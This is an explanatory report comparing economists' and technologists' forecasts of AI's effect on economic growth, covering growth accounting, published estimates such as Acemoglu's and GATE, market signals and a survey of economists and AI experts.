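# Why economists forecast smaller growth effects from AI than technologists and AI researchers do

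## What the forecasts measure and who makes them

Economists and the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Some people in both groups think AI is advancing fast, but the two groups' growth forecasts often differ by a factor of ten or more.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a forecast typical of the industry on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026: "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy". The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. Even that is high for economists, most of whom expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to current growth of about 2 percent. Published forecasts range from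 0.1 to 30 points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

Moll and Imas call the uncertainty enormous and decline to call their number a forecast, but Moll has bet on a related claim. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, who win if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a deep recession does not count. At these four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. The bet is therefore consistent with MacAskill thinking such a year unlikely and with Moll giving it a one-in-ten chance.

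### What the numbers count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that value after inflation. GDP can grow because people work more hours in total or because they produce more per hour. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so its growth reflects only the second source.

An hour of work can yield more simply because the worker has more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves that out: it is output per combined unit of labor and capital, the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. The standard accounting identity ties the measures together:

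$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$ is GDP growth, $g_A$ is TFP growth, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth of capital and labor, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which textbooks often set at about a third. Suppose AI adds one point to TFP growth and firms then increase their capital at the same rate as output. Labor productivity growth rises by $1/(1-\alpha)$ points, which is 1.5 when $\alpha$ is a third. Two forecasters with the same view of AI can therefore publish different numbers, 1 point for TFP growth and 1.5 for labor productivity growth, which readers may mistake for a disagreement if they don't notice that the measures differ.

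The word "percent" can also mislead. When growth goes from 2 to 3 percent, it rises by one percentage point, or by 50 percent. Economists and technologists disagree most about added growth, which is the number of percentage points a year by which AI raises growth above what it would otherwise have been. Calculating it requires a baseline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey that asked five groups the same questions, gives 2.0 percent as the typical medium-run forecast for the United States from government agencies and private forecasters. Against that baseline, Amodei's range implies 8 to 18 points of added growth, and the range from Moll and Imas implies 2 to 3.

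None of these metrics measures wellbeing. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. Amodei similarly argues that if AI helps cure diseases, much of the benefit goes to patients as value beyond what they pay.

### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose AI makes an economy 10 percent more productive over ten years and then adds nothing more. Growth runs about a percentage point faster during those years and then returns to its old rate, but output stays 10 percent higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. In a growth effect, AI permanently raises the growth rate, say from 2 to 3 percent. After ten years that economy is also about 10 percent larger than it would have been, and nobody could tell the two apart from GDP figures alone. After fifty years the level effect is still 10 percent, while the growth effect has reached 63 percent.

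Most of the disputed forecasts cover about a decade, so a figure for added growth often leaves unclear whether the forecaster expects AI to make economies permanently richer (a level effect) or to make them grow permanently faster (a growth effect). AI Frontiers sets out the argument for each. Electrification and computers made economies permanently richer but did not permanently raise their growth rates, which suggests a level effect for AI as well. The argument for a growth effect is that if AI systems can produce new ideas, the supply of ideas no longer depends on the number of human researchers.

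Confusing totals with yearly rates can badly distort a comparison. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek has growth of 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers calls the difference 25-fold, but this compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate. Karger and colleagues convert Acemoglu's figure to about 0.07 percentage points a year, which makes Korinek's more than 200 times as large.

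### What compounding does to small differences

Growth compounds, because each year's increase builds on the last. An economy that starts at 100 and grows at a steady rate $g$ reaches $100 \times (1+g)^n$ after $n$ years.

| Growth a year | Time to double | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 122 | 164 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 141 | 236 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 259 | 1,083 |
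| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 | 70,564 |

Annual growth has recently been about 2 percent. Economists in the five-group survey expected 3.5 percent if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Amodei's range starts at 10 percent. The threshold for "explosive growth" is usually 30 percent. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains this threshold as an order of magnitude above historical rates, applied to world GDP.

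After 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5 percent a year would be 44 percent larger than one growing at the trend rate of 2 percent. An economy growing at 30 percent would be 430 times as large as the one on trend. Someone who expects 30 percent growth at some point in the 2030s may not expect a gap that large, because they may not expect growth to stay at 30 percent for 25 years.

Moll and Imas think people would make fewer wild forecasts if they first asked how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and only then worked out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is now. Growth would also have to build up gradually, so the later years would need faster growth. If growth stayed at 2 percent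 for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 would take about 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten.

### Two forecasts in one

Any forecast of AI's effect on growth combines predictions about what AI will be able to do and how the economy will use it. Karger and colleagues call such forecasts "joint forecasts" of capabilities and diffusion, where diffusion is the spread of an available technology through firms and households. Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

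Amodei separates his forecast of AI's capabilities from his forecast of the revenue it will produce. He gives about even odds that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within one to three years, and something like 95 to 99 percent that it will exist within ten. He is less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He says it could take a year or two, or even five, though he doubts it would take that long. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. A new drug, for example, still has to be manufactured and approved by regulators however quickly an AI system finds it, and he recalls that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

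Moll and Imas think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predict is already happening, but they disagree with Amodei about its effect on the economy.

A single growth number hides all this. Imagine two forecasters who both expect 3 percent growth. One gives very capable AI a 10 percent chance and expects 12 percent growth if it arrives. The other gives it a 50 percent chance and expects only 4 percent growth. Both expect 2 percent if it does not arrive. The sums are

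$$0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$$

so the two of them publish the same forecast while disagreeing about the odds of powerful AI and about what it would do. The 3 percent is an unconditional forecast: it takes everything into account, including doubt about how far AI will advance. The 12 and the 4 are conditional forecasts, which assume that AI reaches a stated level. Comparing one person's conditional forecast with another's unconditional one can produce a large gap between people who hold much the same views.

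### Who the economists and technologists are

In this report, economists are academic and institutional researchers in economics, including university faculty and staff at bodies such as the OECD. Technologists are people who build AI, lead AI companies or do research on AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham draws nearly the same line between "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) starts from his chart of forecasts.

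Some forecasters belong to both groups. Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia who has long modeled very fast growth. His 18 percent figure assumes that AI can do nearly all human work, so it is little indication of how likely he thinks that scenario is. In 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its economic research team, on leave from the university. There, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out three paths for the US economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the mildest path, and GDP grows 15 percent a year in the most extreme. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the company does not say which path is most likely.

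Charles Jones, Korinek's co-author, is even harder to place in one camp. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti as an example of economists' caution. The Jones and Tonetti paper suggests that AI will leave output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Jones's two numbers are consistent because the 15 percent holds only under the assumptions of an extreme scenario.

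Not all AI researchers forecast faster growth. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he expected growth to stay in its 2 percent pattern. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in GDP data and could not find them. He argued that such technologies spread so slowly that their effects average out into the same curve, and he expected the same of AI. Seven months later he joined Anthropic, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI's Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic To Boost Claude Research* (2026).

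Karpathy's 2 percent is a forecast of total growth, not the growth AI adds. His interviewer suggested that AI would help keep the economy on its 2 percent path, as the internet had, and Karpathy agreed. If growth would slow without AI, then 2 percent growth includes a contribution from AI, perhaps a sizeable one.

Technologists at the same company also disagree. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, arguing that the physical world resists digital change. His range is below Amodei's 10 to 20 percent and includes the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas propose.

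### The explanations on offer

People who have tried to account for the gap between the two groups have mostly reached for one or more of five explanations:

- Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, as Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes, and economists start from that record.
- Production depends on some tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply, known as weak links or bottleneck tasks, and these may hold back total output however cheap the other tasks become.
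- Firms may take years to reorganize around AI, and regulation, licensing and liability rules may slow them further.
- Economists may expect AI itself to advance less than technologists do.
- Economists may follow AI research less closely than technologists do, and so underestimate how fast its capabilities are improving.

Economists counter that technologists extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy, and so overlook how slowly it absorbs a new technology. Moll and Imas give this as their main explanation for double-digit growth forecasts.

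## Published forecasts and their assumptions

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 estimates of added growth published between March 2023 and September 2025. Ten are no higher than 1.5 percentage points a year. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, puts the figure at 2.5, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek put it at 2.8. The two highest estimates are 18, from a scenario by Korinek and Suh, and 30, from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI.

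These 14 estimates are not fully independent. The BIS took its productivity assumption from Goldman Sachs and Baily's team. Five estimates use a formula that Daron Acemoglu introduced. Korinek co-wrote both the paper that estimates 2.8 and the one that estimates 18, so part of the gap is between two papers by the same economist.

The table below shows seven estimates that span the range. The lowest is from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) gives the estimate of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) gives two estimates, and the table shows the one that uses Acemoglu's formula. The other four rows use Cunningham's quotations from the OECD's 2024 study, a 2023 Goldman Sachs report, Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper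 and Epoch AI's 2025 paper on GATE.

| Forecast | Added growth, points a year | Horizon | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP) | 10 years | Firms profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton (Arnon) | 0.15 (TFP) | To 2035 | AI spreads about as earlier digital technologies did |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | 10 years | AI cuts the cost of the tasks it affects by 30% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (TFP) | 10 years | Firms profitably use AI for 30% of tasks |
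| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 (labor productivity) | 10 years, starting after widespread adoption | AI could take over up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | About 16 (GDP) | 20 years to full automation | AI learns to do every task |
| GATE | About 27 (world GDP) | By 2035 | Investment in computing rises about fifty-fold |

Cunningham lists 18 and 30 percent as added growth, but they are total growth rates. Subtracting normal growth, about 2 percent in rich countries and 3 percent for the world, gives the 16 and 27 percentage points in the table.

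Two estimates from 2026 are at the upper end of what economists had published before, and still far below 16. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to US TFP growth, compared with a maximum of 0.6 in their 2024 study for the OECD. In a talk prepared for MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London gives a central estimate of up to 1 point of labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

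The best-known forecasts from technologists come from essays, interviews and tweets, which makes their assumptions harder to check. Moll and Imas cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. They also cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take that to mean growth of 100 percent a year.

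### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu starts from Hulten's theorem, a result about how small improvements add up across an economy. If a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by 1 percent (20 percent of 5 percent). A forecaster then needs only the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu counts about 20 percent of US tasks as "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them, based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He then assumes that within ten years firms will find AI worth paying for in 23 percent of the exposed tasks. That figure comes from a computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues, who compared what AI would cost firms with what it would save them. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all tasks in which firms would find AI worth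 paying for, 4.6 percent.

The saving per task comes from two studies of people at work. AI raised productivity by 14 percent among customer service agents and by 40 percent among people doing professional writing. Acemoglu takes the average, 27 percent, as the saving in labor cost. Labor makes up only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The gain in TFP over ten years is therefore

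$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66 percent. The better-known 0.71 percent comes from a draft of April 2024, in which Acemoglu put labor's share of the cost at 57 percent and so arrived at a saving of 15.4 percent. Both versions come to about 0.07 points a year.

GDP would rise by more than TFP because firms would also invest in more equipment. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by about 1.1 percent over the decade, and by 1.8 percent at most.

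Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, the right action leads directly to the result, and anyone can tell whether the result is good. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's circumstances and a doctor may not learn for a long time whether it was right. When Acemoglu assumes smaller savings on hard tasks, his estimate drops to 0.53 percent.

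### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and get a growth effect roughly ten times as large as his. They also calculate a range from the lowest and highest inputs they consider defensible, and the low end matches his result.

| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 draft | Aghion and Bunel, central | Aghion and Bunel, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 68% |
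| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel's best argument concerns the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23 percent figure at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. They projected that the share would reach around 50 percent after ten years if computing costs kept falling by about 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if costs halved every year. Using 50 percent in Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else raises the result from 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

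Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure, 60 percent, makes the largest difference to their forecast and has the weakest support. It comes from a study that rated the abilities a job calls for rather than its tasks, and studies that rated tasks found 18.5 to 20 percent. The formula uses a share of GDP, which the ability study did not estimate, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the 60 percent figure is close to that share. If they had kept exposure at 20 percent and changed only the other two inputs, their estimate would have been 2.3 percent over ten years instead of 6.8 percent.

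Another part of the spread comes from two economists interpreting the same ratings differently. Arnon and Acemoglu both use the work of Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon finds 40 percent of GDP exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. The category scored 0.5 was defined as tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of a task, and he dropped the whole category because he counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it.

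Arnon keeps the 23 percent, so just under 10 percent of GDP is affected at first. He assumes that labor savings grow from 25 percent to 40 percent over the coming decades, and he adds a timetable for adoption, which Acemoglu's formula lacks. He projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new uses. AI raises TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, but this is almost entirely a gain in the level of TFP, not a lasting increase in its growth rate.

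Aghion and Bunel base their other estimate on earlier technologies instead of tasks. Labor productivity growth in the United States rose from 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread. In Europe it rose from 1.8 percent before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, during electrification. AI will add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it is like computers and the internet, or 1.3 points if it is like electrification. The method can't produce a much larger number because it assumes that AI will resemble an earlier technology.

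With very generous inputs, the formula gives a gain of about 2.7 percent a year, some 40 times Acemoglu's yearly figure but still far below what Amodei expects. These inputs assume that 60 percent of tasks are exposed, firms use AI for all of them, and AI halves the tasks' total cost, including equipment. The gain over ten years is then 0.6 × 1 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, not for inputs this large. If AI halved the cost of every task in the economy, the formula would give a gain of 50 percent, but the same resources would produce twice as much. Doubling productivity in ten years means TFP growth of 7.2 percent a year. GDP would grow nearly 11 percent a year if firms also added capital as fast as output grew. So standard growth accounting allows double-digit growth, but AI would have to halve the cost of practically everything within a decade, including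 building houses and caring for patients.

### What the low forecasts leave out

The low forecasts rely on studies of AI systems that are now several years old. The writing study used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, and the ratings of exposed tasks date from 2023. Using these results for the 2030s assumes that AI will improve little, unless the forecast allows for progress separately. Arnon does this by letting the savings grow, and Aghion and Bunel do it by letting costs fall. Neither forecast lets AI take on tasks originally rated as beyond its abilities, though Arnon's exposed share of GDP grows as the sectors that use AI expand.

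The formula also leaves out new products, such as new drugs or services, because it measures how much cheaper existing work becomes. Arnon says his estimate does not cover new products or new kinds of work.

Faster research could matter more because it could raise the growth rate of output rather than only its level. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI used in research to the microscope, which helped scientists make further discoveries. The estimates by Arnon and by Aghion and Bunel leave out faster research. Acemoglu says that either faster research or a larger share of tasks affected by AI would raise his estimate considerably.

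Research's possible contribution to growth within a decade is unclear. In a model for Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues find that research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because it still depends on physical work such as running experiments. They think this is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways better AI speeds up further AI development.

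Including some of the missing effects would lower the forecasts. Arnon does not count any decline in product quality. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs and could keep out innovative competitors. They think the same thing happened after the internet boom. Acemoglu mentions the cost of reorganizing firms around AI.

### What the high forecasts assume

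In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing power they require, and AI takes over a task once it has enough to do it. The 18 percent comes from a scenario in which AI can do every task within 20 years. Ordinarily the supply of workers limits growth, because an extra machine is of little use without someone to run it. Once machines can do all the work, the economy can grow by building more of them. Wages in this scenario fall by about 85 percent. In their business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so some always remain for people.

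GATE also models how AI reaches that point. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, present it as a way to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI. In the model, spending on computing produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks. This makes the economy richer, and the added wealth pays for more computing. Growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to passages Cunningham quotes.

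GATE projects implausibly high investment in AI. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes. The planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, and investment in computing would rise to more than 10 percent of world GDP. Actual investment has been far smaller, and real companies have to raise the money from investors who do not know whether AI will pay off.

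GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth in the US" over the next ten years. He said the model gives such growth for some reasonable inputs, but that he expects it to take longer and that the model may be wrong. The highest number in Cunningham's list is therefore a result under stated assumptions, while Acemoglu's 0.07 points is equal to or slightly above what he expects.

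### Whether the dispute is about AI

Cunningham thinks the dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics". The estimates that share Acemoglu's formula support this view. Aghion and Bunel use the formula but get ten times Acemoglu's result, mainly because they expect AI to be useful for more tasks and to become cheaper.

Korinek and colleagues show the same over a wider range, using one economic model for three scenarios whose results run from one camp's numbers to nearly the other's. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the middle one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, AI handles 4 percent of tasks by 2030 (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026), which is close to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues compare the middle scenario with the Goldman Sachs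 forecast and the extreme one with Korinek and Suh and with GATE.

But several of the inputs that change between these scenarios describe the economy more than AI, such as how widely firms use AI for the tasks it can do and how many new tasks appear for workers as AI takes over old ones. The model also leaves out demand. Nolan points out that people who lose their jobs would normally spend less, which could slow growth in the extreme scenario.

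The share of tasks exposed to AI can depend on assumptions about the economy as well as the technology. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modeled European regulation by halving exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors that the rules affect, which reduced the estimated productivity gain by over 30 percent. Someone who saw only the lower exposure figure might conclude that the IMF economists doubted the technology.

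Cunningham's claim therefore only partly fits the published papers. It also conflicts with the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which experts disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects and less about how fast AI would advance.

### The limits of comparing published forecasts

These forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. The Goldman Sachs figure of 1.5 points is for labor productivity, while the OECD's figure of about 0.5 is for TFP. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between them to different views of regulation and other barriers to adoption, but the OECD study also gives a range for labor productivity, 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the top of that range is 60 percent of the Goldman Sachs figure.

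The forecasts also cover different places and periods. The IMF estimate is for Europe over five years, while GATE covers the whole world. Forecasts for Europe tend to be lower partly because the office work and services that AI affects most make up a smaller share of its economy. The Goldman Sachs forecast covers ten years that begin only after AI is in widespread use, so it could be right even if AI adds almost nothing to growth in the 2020s. According to Goldman Sachs, earlier productivity booms started about 20 years after the breakthrough behind them, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology.

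A larger problem is that these forecasts come from people who chose to publish them, not from a random sample of economists. People write papers on AI and growth because they find the question interesting or think that others have it wrong, and an economist who expects 2 percent growth to continue may see nothing to publish. Few technologists write growth models. The papers can show which assumptions lead to which forecasts, but not what the typical economist or technologist believes.

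### What financial markets imply

Investors' expectations about AI affect prices through their trades, even if they never publish a forecast. If they thought AI would soon make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Fear of human extinction would also discourage saving. Björkegren (2025) explains in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that long-term interest rates should therefore rise in either case.

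In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds (the interest investors earn on them) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drops were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, the drops imply that the average release either lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made them think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, were slightly less likely.

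Yields can also fall when investors expect faster growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute that the drop is bad news for AI optimists. Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors might accept lower interest on them. Or the gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy households, which save much of their income and put some of it into bonds. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

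Share prices are even harder to interpret, because a rise may reflect higher expected profits at particular companies rather than faster growth across the economy. Company spending is another source of evidence. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that the large sums US technology firms are investing in AI, together with industry forecasts, imply high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty.

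## Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

Karger and colleagues asked samples of economists and AI experts the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist and the median AI expert both forecast that the US economy would grow 2.5 percent a year to 2030.

### How the five-group survey worked

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers who study AI policy at US think tanks and similar organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate predictions. Most of those in the sample had finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Karger and colleagues combine the company employees and the policy researchers into one group of "AI experts" in most of their results.

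All the economists had doctorates, and nearly all qualified through a citation record or a post at a leading institution. Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technological change and 24 on the economics of AI. Only two came from a list of well-known economists that included every living Nobel laureate in the field. The survey took about eight hours, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Respondents forecast average yearly GDP growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. For each period, they gave an unconditional forecast, then one for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

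| By the end of 2030, AI can | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Help laboratories make fast but incremental advances | Finish years of research in months or days |
| Software | Do half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Match or beat every human freelancer |
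| Writing | Produce respectable short stories | Draft novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film contract |
| Housework | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do the dishes in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if an AI system that has it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing work it is capable of. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and AI experts gave it 16 percent.

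### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast, with the range that contains the middle half of its forecasts in parentheses.

| GDP growth, percent a year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, unconditional | 2.5 (2.0–3.0) | 2.5 (2.1–3.2) | 2.5 (2.3–2.9) | 2.4 (2.0–3.0) |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3 (2.9–4.5) | 3.7 (3.0–6.0) | 3.7 (3.0–5.0) | 3.5 (3.0–5.0) |
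| 2045–2049, unconditional | 2.5 (2.0–3.0) | 3.0 (2.1–5.5) | 2.5 (2.2–3.1) | 3.0 (2.0–4.0) |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5 (3.0–4.5) | 5.3 (3.1–10.0) | 4.0 (2.6–5.0) | 4.5 (3.1–7.0) |

Published growth forecasts differ by nearly 30 points, but in the survey the two professions' unconditional median forecasts are the same for the late 2020s and half a point apart for the late 2040s. The gap is wider, at 1.8 points, only in the forecasts for the late 2040s that assume rapid AI progress.

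Economists in the survey differ more from official forecasters than from AI experts. Karger and colleagues collected nine forecasts of annual US economic growth for 2025–2029 from government agencies, international bodies and private firms. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the White House budget office's is 2.8. For the late 2040s they found two forecasts, 1.3 and 1.6 percent, both well below the economists' 2.5. Still, the economists' forecast is only slightly above the 2.4 percent a year that the US economy grew in the five years before 2025.

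The slow scenario gives a rough idea of how much of the 2.5 percent comes from AI. In that scenario, economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 is 2.0 percent, the same as the typical official forecast, and AI experts' is 2.3 percent. The possibility of faster AI progress adds about half a point to the economists' forecast and 0.2 points to the AI experts'. These estimates are rough because they are differences between medians, and AI's full contribution is larger because the slow scenario already includes some benefit from AI. But there is no sign here that AI experts expect AI to add more to growth this decade than economists do.

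Even the forecasts for the rapid scenario are much lower than those technologists give in public. Economists forecast 3.5 percent growth, a rate the United States last exceeded over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, according to Karger and colleagues. AI experts forecast 5.3 percent, which would be exceptional for a rich country but is about half the low end of Amodei's 10 to 20 percent.

A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more for the late 2040s under rapid progress, which the medians don't show. Another quarter forecast 3.1 percent or less, almost the same as the lowest quarter of economists. So the AI experts differ from the economists in how many of them give high forecasts. The AI experts' median is imprecise because only 47 of them gave usable answers to the growth questions. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 7.0 percent, compared with 3.0 to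 4.0 percent for the economists' median.

The 1.8-point gap may arise because AI experts expect more investment in machines and data centers. It does not seem to come from different views about productivity, since both groups' median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2040s is 2.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. In this scenario, AI experts forecast that workers' share of income would fall to 40 percent, leaving 60 percent for capital. If the workforce stayed the same size, capital would have to grow about 4.7 percent a year to bring GDP growth to 5.3 percent. The same calculation with the economists' medians, including a 45 percent share for workers, gives capital growth of 1.8 percent. The calculation is crude because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the two groups disagree about how much an economy with very capable AI would invest.

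### The reasons respondents gave

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to explain their forecasts in writing, used language models to identify and count the themes, and checked the results by hand. Economists often wrote that AI would raise productivity, especially if it sped up research, but gave many reasons to expect the gains to come slowly.

The most common reason economists gave was slow diffusion. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. One said that the typical manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. That economist expected AI to spread faster, but still too slowly for dramatic changes within five years. Some also noted that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, and that chips are scarce.

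Others expected AI's gains to make up for losses from an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change and political instability. An economist who forecast 4 percent growth to 2030, among the highest forecasts in the survey, thought AI would add about 2 points, some of which would offset such problems. That estimate of AI's contribution is higher than nearly all of economists' published estimates, which is easy to miss from the total growth forecast alone.

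Several economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. One who forecast 1.5 percent questioned whether GDP would include the benefits at all, since many uses of ChatGPT are free and AI may make services such as medical diagnosis cheaper.

Economists and AI experts mostly raised the same themes. This counts against the idea that technologists in general overlook how slowly economies absorb technology, but the evidence is thin because the nine full answers about growth that Karger and colleagues print all come from economists and superforecasters. AI policy researchers mentioned a possible investment bubble more than any other group did. One warned that if AI disappoints investors, companies will find it hard to raise more money.

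Past growth was the leading reason only among superforecasters, though economists also mentioned it often. It is a sensible starting point for most economic forecasts, and relying on it may be why superforecasters' unconditional forecasts vary so little. It is less useful in the rapid scenario, which has no precedent, and superforecasters' forecasts for that scenario vary much more.

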